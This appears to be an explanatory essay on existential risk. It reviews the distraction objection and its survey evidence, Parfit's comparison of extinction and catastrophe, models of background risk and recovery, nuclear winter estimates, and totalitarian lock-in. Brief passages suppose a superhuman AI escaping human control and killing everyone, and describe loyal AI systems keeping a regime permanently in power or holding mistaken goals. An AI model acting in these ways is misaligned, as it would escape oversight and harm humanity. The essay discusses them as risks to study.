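In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) list the harms they think a focus on extinction pushes aside: biased algorithms, false information that AI systems present as fact, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. Such harms fall most heavily on people who already have little power. Jecker and colleagues also see a conflict of interest when the heads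 of AI companies lead the public debate on AI ethics, since they profit from the technology they warn about. They recommend using a "wide-angle lens" to consider existential risk seriously alongside present harms, the benefits of AI and dangers such as antimicrobial resistance.

The distraction objection depends on attention being limited. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after a public statement on extinction in May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observe that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and funders also have to choose what to prioritise. They think work on present harms also helps to prevent later disasters, while prioritising extinction risk may hinder work on present harms. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make AI companies less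 transparent and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction from superintelligent AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they do not want research on extinction to stop. They compare the case for this ranking to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive. The comparison works only if the probability is tiny. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.4 per cent chance. If ten billion people were alive at the time, that would be an expected 40 million deaths (0.004 × 10 billion), without assuming an infinite penalty or counting future generations. Richards and colleagues would say that the estimate is too high, so the disagreement is more about AI than about the category.

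AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has a more fundamental objection. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present risks and work on long-term risks could in theory support each other. They think this becomes impossible once people multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost endless number of future lives, because no violation of anyone's rights today can count for as much. They call the apparent fairness of such calculations an "illusion of neutrality". Concentrating on extinction seems uncontroversial because nearly everyone agrees it is bad, but values such as dignity and justice then get less weight because they are hard to express as numbers.

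This criticism applies to strong longtermism, not to everyone who worries about extinction. Loi and colleagues themselves describe a chain of events in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can deal with an existential threat. On that account, a researcher who wanted only to prevent extinction would still have a reason to protect rights.

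### Does attention to one risk reduce attention to another?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to the distraction objection. It divides the objection into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. Interested parties have argued both positions, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and Agüera y Arcas, on the other side, is a vice president at Google.

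Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claims that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI or diverts lawmakers, public interest and funding from AI's current harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence gathered by Erich Grunewald in 2023 that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. They concede that some trade-offs are possible, since work such as cleaning biased data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

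Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, instead treat the vetoed bill as a sign that speculative dangers now shape policy at the expense of present ones. They also note that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Although the bill was vetoed, legislators spent time on it that they could have spent on something else. Growing interest in AI ethics does not rule out distraction either, because that interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

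### The survey experiments

An experiment can make the comparison missing from those examples. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

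One group of participants read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

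The table compares the group that read about existential risks with the control group. Distraction would show up as a negative number in the rows on immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | Study | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
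|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
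| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In Study 1, it increased concern about immediate harms. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

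Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there, 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A slight distraction is therefore possible, but a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one from each category.

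### What an online experiment can show

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about attention, because asking people to rate a harm also reminds them of it, and someone reading a newspaper article about extinction gets no such reminder. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years.

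The main limitation of the experiments is that they tested individuals, while politicians, funders and editors have to divide fixed amounts of time, money and space. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI a year and gives three to extinction, only seven remain for everything else, even if every member is as worried about biased algorithms as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes stated the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

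A better test of institutions would be to count the hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after a burst of talk about extinction, such as the one in May 2023. The results would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's release six months earlier had increased interest in every kind of AI risk.

Campaigners may have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talking about extinction is a poor way to hold the public's attention, though it might still hold that of a minister or a wealthy donor.

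### Narrower and wider definitions

Cremer and Kemp's objection is strongest against definitions based on value, including Bostrom's, Ord's and the one the Future of Life Institute uses for grants. It is much weaker against the American law that defines existential risk as human extinction, because officials can apply that law without deciding what an ideal future would be. The distraction objection concerns how people use the term, so it could apply under any definition. Jecker and colleagues even adopt a definition that Bostrom helped to write.

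Changing the definition to answer one objection can make the other harder to answer. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the debate about AI concerns extinction. This would remove most of the disputed value judgements, but it would also exclude surveillance, lost freedom and everything else on Jecker's list. A wider definition, such as the one implied by the Center for Humane Technology's work, would include these present harms, but its users would have to decide what makes a human life go well. Cremer and Kemp do not want a small group to settle that kind of question for everyone.

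## Whether extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors

Limiting "existential risk" to extinction makes most sense if extinction is far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that it is, in the 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. As Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* recounts, Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war in which 99 per cent of people die, and a nuclear war that nobody survives.

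Almost everyone would rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. In a world of eight billion people, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. Parfit expected most people to find the first difference greater, but thought the second was much greater. The descendants of 80 million survivors could rebuild civilisation and go on for as long as humanity would have done anyway, whereas extinction would end that future too.

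### Whether people who are never born count

Parfit's conclusion follows easily from the total view in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whoever has it, so the absence of happy future people is a loss. Hear This Idea gives the philosopher Nick Beckstead's rough estimate of how long humanity's future might be. Beckstead assumed at least a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance that it survives 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion, or 10 billion years. Compared with that, the few centuries that survivors might need to rebuild hardly matter.

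The total view has an awkward implication, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so the second population is better under the total view. Averaging wellbeing instead of adding it up has a worse implication. If the only person alive is in agony, adding a billion people in very slightly milder agony would count as an improvement because it raises the average.

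Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is not worse for people who are never conceived, because they never exist. On a strict version of this view, only the deaths of existing people count, so Parfit's first difference (between peace and a war that kills 99% of people) is about 99 times the second (between that war and one that kills everyone).

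The person-affecting view has its own difficulty, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government policy uses up a resource and leaves people two centuries later much poorer. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive by then would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, and so there is nothing wrong with it on a strict person-affecting view.

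Robert Adams views humanity's future as a vast shared project. On this view, extinction differs in kind from a war whose survivors continue the project, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require adding up wellbeing. If the survivors instead spend the rest of history struggling to find food, much of the difference disappears.

### How background risk shortens the future

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and still doubts that preventing extinction is enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less there is to gain from surviving any one danger, because another is likely to follow.

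His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 centuries.

Suppose people halve the risk, but only for the present century. If the risk was 20 per cent, this adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth 5v (this century and the four that humanity can expect afterwards), so the gain is 0.1 × 5v = 0.5v. If the risk was 2 per cent, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.01 × 50v = 0.5v. The gain is the same whatever the initial risk. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth just one century of human life, which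 is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

Thorstad does not separate extinction from catastrophes with survivors, but his model can be used to test Parfit's comparison. Suppose the survivors of the war that kills 99 per cent of people take five centuries to recover, those centuries are worth nothing, and the risk of extinction stays the same throughout.

| | Risk of 0.1% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
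|---|---|---|
| Peace | 999v | 4v |
| War that kills 99%, then recovery | 994v | 1.3v |
| War that kills everyone | 0 | 0 |
| First difference | 5v | 2.7v |
| Second difference | 994v | 1.3v |

When the background risk is low, the second difference is about 200 times the first, as Parfit would expect. When it is high, the first difference is twice the second, because something else will probably kill the survivors' descendants before they have had much of a future. Someone who accepts the total view can therefore still reject Parfit's answer solely because they expect the background risk to be high.

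The usual reply is that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous value of preventing extinction, but only if the dangerous period is short and the world afterwards is very safe. Assume again a risk of 20 per cent per century, which people cut to 18 per cent for this century only. That reduction is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, but less than half a century if the danger lasts twenty centuries.

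Beckstead's estimate needs far greater safety than that. For humanity to have a 1 per cent chance of surviving a billion years at a constant level of risk, the risk would have to be about one in two million per century. (A 1 per cent chance that humanity will soon become almost perfectly safe would also be enough.)

Thorstad thinks the reasons to expect such safety are weak. Economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on protecting themselves, since they have more to lose and less need to consume more. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk, so his case is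 incomplete as a reply to people who expect that.

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference was greater.

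Each participant saw one of five versions. The plain version only stated the outcomes. In a second, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in a third it made people infertile without killing them. A fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The last described a very long future, "better than today in every conceivable way", which humanity would reach unless it went extinct.

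The table shows the share of participants who found the second difference greater, and so judged extinction uniquely bad. Sample sizes are in brackets.

| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
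| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. When the future was sure to be very good, however, most people in every group agreed with him. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and infertility versions support the first half of this explanation, since they mention no distant future and still moved the British answers a long way. (Among Americans, the effect of the infertility version was not statistically significant.)

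The result for the very good future is harder to interpret, because participants who read that version were also told that humanity would recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe. The plain version did not mention recovery, so a participant who read it and doubted that civilisation could survive the loss of four-fifths of humanity had good reason to find the first difference greater, whatever they thought about future generations. Some of the change from 23 to 77 per cent may therefore reflect beliefs about recovery rather than moral views.

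More recent surveys suggest that the public does not treat extinction as a uniquely serious problem. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70 per cent of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad. Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought it should be society's highest priority only if the chance of extinction this century was at least 30 per cent. A short course in expected value did not lead participants to give it higher priority. The surveys did not ask about catastrophes with survivors, so they cannot show whether opinion on Parfit's question has changed since 2019.

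### Which catastrophes would leave survivors

Parfit's comparison matters in practice because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh finds, most of the suspected causes of extinction probably would not kill everyone. Researchers once thought the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity, but newer evidence suggests otherwise. An asteroid as large as the one that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs might cause extinction, though some scholars think groups of people would survive even that. To cause extinction, a natural pandemic would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how one could.

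The clearest exceptions are new or hypothetical. A superhuman AI system outside human control might change the environment in ways that killed everyone, because it was indifferent to human survival. Mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies not yet developed may be the greatest direct threat. But total extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once, so for most known dangers the important question is what the survivors could do next.

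### The case that survivors would rebuild

Even Parfit's 99 per cent war would leave 80 million people, far more than were alive when farming began. They would have books, seeds, tools and cities full of metal already mined and refined. They would also know that electricity, vaccines and artificial fertiliser are possible, which their inventors had to find out. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people who lost it could invent it again.

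Food would be the first problem, and there may be ways to produce it without farming. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could probably build enough food factories to feed its population before its stores ran out, even if agriculture failed without warning when stocks were at their lowest point of the year. The factories could make protein from single-celled organisms, but this does not provide complete nutrition. They would also have to produce other foods or supplements, which the report considers possible but challenging.

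This is encouraging for a crop disease or a volcanic winter, which would leave factories standing. It is less relevant to a nuclear war, because the calculation assumes that the country still has its present factories, infrastructure and supply chains. The calculation also estimates what a country could do, but its government might act too late.

### The case that they might not

In Kemp's extinction scenario, a few billion people survive the nuclear winter, but humanity still dies out eventually. Many survivors turn against industrial technology because of the harm it has done. Others try to restart it but lack fuel, because earlier generations used up the easily reached coal, oil and gas, and the rest is too expensive to extract. Fish might have fed the survivors, but damage to the oceans has left too few.

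Fuel is probably a less decisive obstacle than this suggests. People smelted iron with charcoal long before they used coal, and rivers can drive machinery. But charcoal needs forests and water power needs suitable rivers, so industry might return slowly and on a small scale. Farming began independently several times, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, in a country with plenty of accessible coal, and spread from there. History therefore gives much better reason to expect survivors to farm again than to rebuild industry.

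Survivors would also lose skills. A book can explain how a computer chip works, but making a chip takes thousands of specialists and machines that only other advanced machines can produce. If the specialists died or spent twenty years growing food, much of what they know would be lost.

Further disasters could strike before the survivors had recovered. Suppose that they need 1,000 years to rebuild. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a century, they have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving that long (0.99¹⁰). If the risk is 10 per cent a century, their chance falls to about 35 per cent.

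Natural hazards are unlikely to make the risk that high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Over 1,000 years that amounts to at most about one in 870. The evidence comes from a time when people lived in small, scattered groups, so the estimate should apply fairly well to survivors who live that way. It may be too low for people who still depend on power grids and distant suppliers. The main dangers during a recovery would probably be left over from the old civilisation, such as unused weapons, stored pathogens and a damaged climate.

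### How much past collapses can show

According to Kemp, droughts and small changes in climate seem to have helped bring down dozens of empires and kingdoms, including Assyria, the Western Roman Empire and the Khmer Empire. People continued to live in those regions and later formed new states, but they had help from societies that had not collapsed. The Eastern Roman Empire, for example, outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years and preserved much of the ancient world's learning. Most people in those empires also grew food, whereas more than half of humanity now lives in cities. A worldwide collapse would leave no intact society to help survivors recover, and far fewer people who knew how to farm.

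The epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas come closest to the death toll in Parfit's war. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Many peoples survived as communities, which is evidence that losses this large need not lead to extinction. The epidemics are much weaker evidence about rebuilding, because the colonists were taking the survivors' land at the same time.

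Writers also disagree about what collapse means. The philosopher William MacAskill defines it as the loss of the ability to make most industrial and later technologies. Kemp objects that this has little to do with the usual meaning of societal collapse. A country whose government broke up while its factories kept running would have collapsed in the usual sense but not in MacAskill's. "Recovery" is ambiguous in the same way, since survivors might restore laws, cities and trade within a century but not make another computer for a thousand years.

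### A nuclear war that kills five billion people

The often-quoted estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people comes from a chain of climate, crop and fishery models. In the modelled scenario, 4,400 nuclear weapons explode within a week and kill 360 million people directly. Burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion people have no food. Crop production reaches its lowest point a year or two later, about 90 per cent below normal.

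The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food and that nobody adapts by planting hardier crops or growing food without sunlight. These assumptions raise the estimated death toll, but the estimate also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from stronger ultraviolet light.

The model uses the population of 2010, which was 6.7 billion in the countries it covers, so the famine kills about 80 per cent of people, the same share as in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues. If the famine killed the same share of today's eight billion people, only about 1.6 billion would survive, rather than the three billion left by subtracting five billion deaths. Australia and New Zealand would have more food than most countries and probably receive many refugees.

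Most of the dispute over the estimate, including the disagreement with Reisner and colleagues, is about the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) reviewed the evidence at the request of the US Congress but did not model a war itself. It judged that countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the scenario behind the five billion deaths. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people and ecosystems would respond, and noted that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosions to the harvest. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat in a nuclear winter, also treats 150 million tonnes of soot as only one of a range of possibilities.

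Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that scientists largely agree that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world, but disagree about whether a nuclear war would send that much soot so high. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their judgement. This is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but does not show that they are wrong. A United Nations panel is due to publish a new assessment in 2027.

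Whether the war would be an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to the survivors and whose definition one uses. Civilisation collapses in all three cases in the table.

| Definition | Survivors rebuild after 300 years | Survivors live on but never rebuild | The last survivors die after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ord | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, public definition | No | Yes | Yes |
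| Sundaram and Mani | No | Yes | Yes |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, stated aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American law | No | No | Yes |

Greaves's formula does not fit in the table because it uses the chances of each outcome at the time of the war, not what happens later. If the future would be worth much only after a recovery, the war qualifies when the chance of recovery is below 50 per cent (with α at 0.5) or below 10 per cent (with α at 0.9). The Center for Humane Technology has no formal definition to apply.

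### What would settle the question

On the total view, the chance of recovery also determines how much worse extinction is than the war. If humanity has a very long future and survivors have a probability p of recovering fully, the war destroys an expected fraction 1 − p of that future. Extinction destroys all of it, so it is about 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as bad. That makes extinction about 100 times as bad as the war if recovery is 99 per cent likely, but only about twice as bad if recovery is 50 per cent likely.

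Researchers can learn more about some of the facts that p depends on. They can measure how modern building materials burn and how high the smoke rises. Engineers could test whether a small town can make steel, fertiliser and antibiotics without outside supplies, which would show more about recovery than further study of Rome. Thorstad's question about how long the danger will last is also factual but much harder to investigate, because the answer depends on technologies that do not yet exist.

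Whether the absence of future people is a loss is a moral question that none of this research can answer. Suppose two people agree on every fact, including that a war would kill 6.4 billion of today's eight billion people and leave the survivors with a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding. One of them accepts the total view, expects a long future and concludes that extinction would be about ten times as bad as the war. The other counts only the deaths of people now alive and concludes that extinction would be 1.25 times as bad (8 ÷ 6.4).

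## When a loss of human freedom or wellbeing counts as permanent

A catastrophe could also leave nearly everyone alive and civilisation running, yet take away people's freedom or make their lives miserable. Bostrom and Ord count such a loss as existential only if humanity can't expect to recover from it. People living through the loss would find that hard to judge. In 1985, for example, few people expected the Soviet Union to be gone within seven years.

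### Severe, long-lasting and irreversible harm

Severity, duration and irreversibility are separate properties of a harm, though people often conflate them. The Khmer Rouge killed between a fifth and a quarter of Cambodia's population, but ruled for less than four years. Slavery under European rule in the Americas lasted more than 350 years before governments abolished it. The deaths in both cases were irreversible, but later generations could live without the harm. An irreversible harm can also be slight, as in Bostrom's example of the loss of a species of beetle. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites a classification of harms from AI that lists severity, timeframe and reversibility separately.

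A loss meets the wider definitions only if it is both irreversible and very severe. Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world with "little or no value".

A permanent loss isn't necessarily irreversible. If people could overthrow a regime at any time but never do, the regime is permanent but not irreversible. Greaves treats permanence and irreversibility as separate conditions that one might add to a definition.

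Ord's standard is looser than the word "unrecoverable" suggests. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes him as writing that a dystopia need not be impossible to escape, or last for millions of years, to be an existential catastrophe. It qualifies if entering it cuts off almost all of humanity's potential, so that when it ends, humanity is much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover. The tyranny that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, which lasts until a supervolcano kills everyone, would qualify. If it fell before the eruption and left people with the prospects they had before the tyranny, Ord would call it a dark age.

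Some definitions of lock-in make a similar allowance. *What is lock-in?* quotes one under which a property of the world need only be very likely to last for a very long time. Greaves's dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow would meet that definition.

### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The examples below come from the dystopia topic page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

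An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone else must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system. It would end at once if they all stopped obeying together, but the others would kill anyone who stopped alone.

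An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Ord thinks Hitler and Stalin proved that a state can become an imperial power while keeping extreme control over its citizens. It is less clear whether either wanted to rule the whole world or could have built a regime that lasted.

A *desired* dystopia is one that most people want. Bostrom's machine civilisation without consciousness is an example. It could arise if people gradually handed their work to AI agents or to digital copies of human minds, until only these remained. Many moral theories would count this as a catastrophe, even if the machines insisted that their lives were worth living. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not mind it.

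Alexander's citizens could escape their dystopia if they only had a way to coordinate, such as a signal that everyone trusts. Orwell's citizens could escape only if the Party weakened or changed its mind. A desired dystopia may be the hardest to leave, because nobody has a reason to try and no police are needed. Most of the research, however, is about enforced dystopias.

### Caplan on world government

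*The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, is the best-known account of how an enforced dystopia could last. Extracts that Caplan posted on the economics site Econlib in 2005 start with how briefly past totalitarian regimes lasted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether these outcomes were a lucky accident.

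Caplan argues that these totalitarian regimes ended or softened because of either defeat in war or the death of a leader. New leaders tended to relax the system, partly because they could see that freer countries were doing better. A regime could shield its future leaders from the outside world, but then it would fall behind its rivals. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

A totalitarian world government would have no foreign army to defeat it and no richer, freer neighbour for its people to envy. Technology could also make succession less of a threat to the regime, for instance by extending a dictator's life or by exposing would-be reformers before they reach high office.

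Caplan also suggests that such a government might arise if climate change or the threat of homemade pathogens persuaded states to unite and watch everyone closely. He notes that fascists and communists both persuaded people that a grave danger called for great sacrifices. Caplan therefore opposes merging countries into larger unions. 80,000 Hours thinks that more global cooperation would help against those same dangers, and is unsure how to weigh this benefit against the risk of such a government.

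Caplan puts the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last "for a thousand years or more" at 5 per cent (as quoted on Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours instead reports this figure as the chance of "perpetual totalitarianism" within 1,000 years, and thinks it much too high because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. A thousand years is 0.001 per cent of 100 million years. On Ord's standard, a regime that fell after a thousand years would count as an existential catastrophe only if it also ruined what came next.

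### The arithmetic of permanence

If a regime has a constant chance q of ending each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half of such regimes end within | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 4 in 100,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 99% | 5 in 100,000 |
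| 7 in 10 million | About a million years | 99.9% | 50% |

Escape looks hopeless to anyone living under a regime that has only a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, but the regime will almost certainly end within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of ending below about 7 in 10 million, far lower than any human institution has achieved.

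The EA Forum page describes North Korea as arguably a stable local dystopia. The regime has lasted 78 years and survived the deaths of two leaders, which counts against any claim that totalitarian states always soften when a leader dies. But its survival is poor evidence of permanence, because a regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would have a 46 per cent chance of lasting 78 years.

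The yearly chance could fall as a regime removes its opponents, or rise as its rulers grow careless. Even so, the table shows how much anyone who predicts permanence has to explain.

### How advanced AI could keep a regime in power

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of a regime's fall. AGI is AI that can do the intellectual work that people do.

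- *Succession.* AI systems do not age. A regime could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies and have them check one another, so that no later ruler could quietly reinterpret the goals.
- *Revolt.* A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse an order. If loyal AI systems did this work, the regime would no longer need people's cooperation.
- *Outside rivals.* An institution with most of the world's military and economic power could stop any competitor from growing strong enough to threaten it.

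Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

The argument has to deal with all three causes. If each year regimes had a 1 per cent chance of falling through a failed succession, 0.5 per cent through revolt and 1 per cent through foreign defeat, half would end within 28 years. If AI eliminated the risks of failed succession and foreign defeat but left the risk of revolt unchanged, half would still end within 138 years.

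Copying could make the very low rates possible. Suppose that five computers each hold the regime's goals, that each has a one in a thousand chance of corruption in a year, and that they restore any damaged copy by majority vote. The goals are lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about one in 100 million, well below 7 in 10 million. But this assumes that the copies fail independently, and a flaw in their shared design could corrupt them all at once.

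Rulers might also fail to give the systems the goals they intended. This would be bad for the rulers and might not help anyone else, because the systems could hold on to the wrong goals just as firmly.

### Reasons to doubt it

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names this possibility of lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

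History gives some reason for doubt. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that war, resistance and failed successions have typically brought totalitarian states down. No state has ever ruled the world, and a world government would not necessarily become totalitarian. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy accepts Caplan's mechanism but guesses that, even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent. One reader of Caplan's extracts added that a world ruler could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse to seize extra powers, as dictators often do.

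Technology also helps rebels, and Ord gives the internet and encrypted messages as examples. He thinks the balance could stay even or shift towards freedom, but he sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control.

These objections are good reasons to think a permanent regime unlikely, but weaker reasons to think one impossible. Every past regime depended on human soldiers and mortal leaders, so the historical record doesn't show how long a regime would last without them.

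### Greaves's secret lock-in

In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made it permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows. Everyone else might reasonably believe, for the rest of human history, that freedom is close. Greaves considers the takeover itself the existential catastrophe, not any later discovery that it was permanent.

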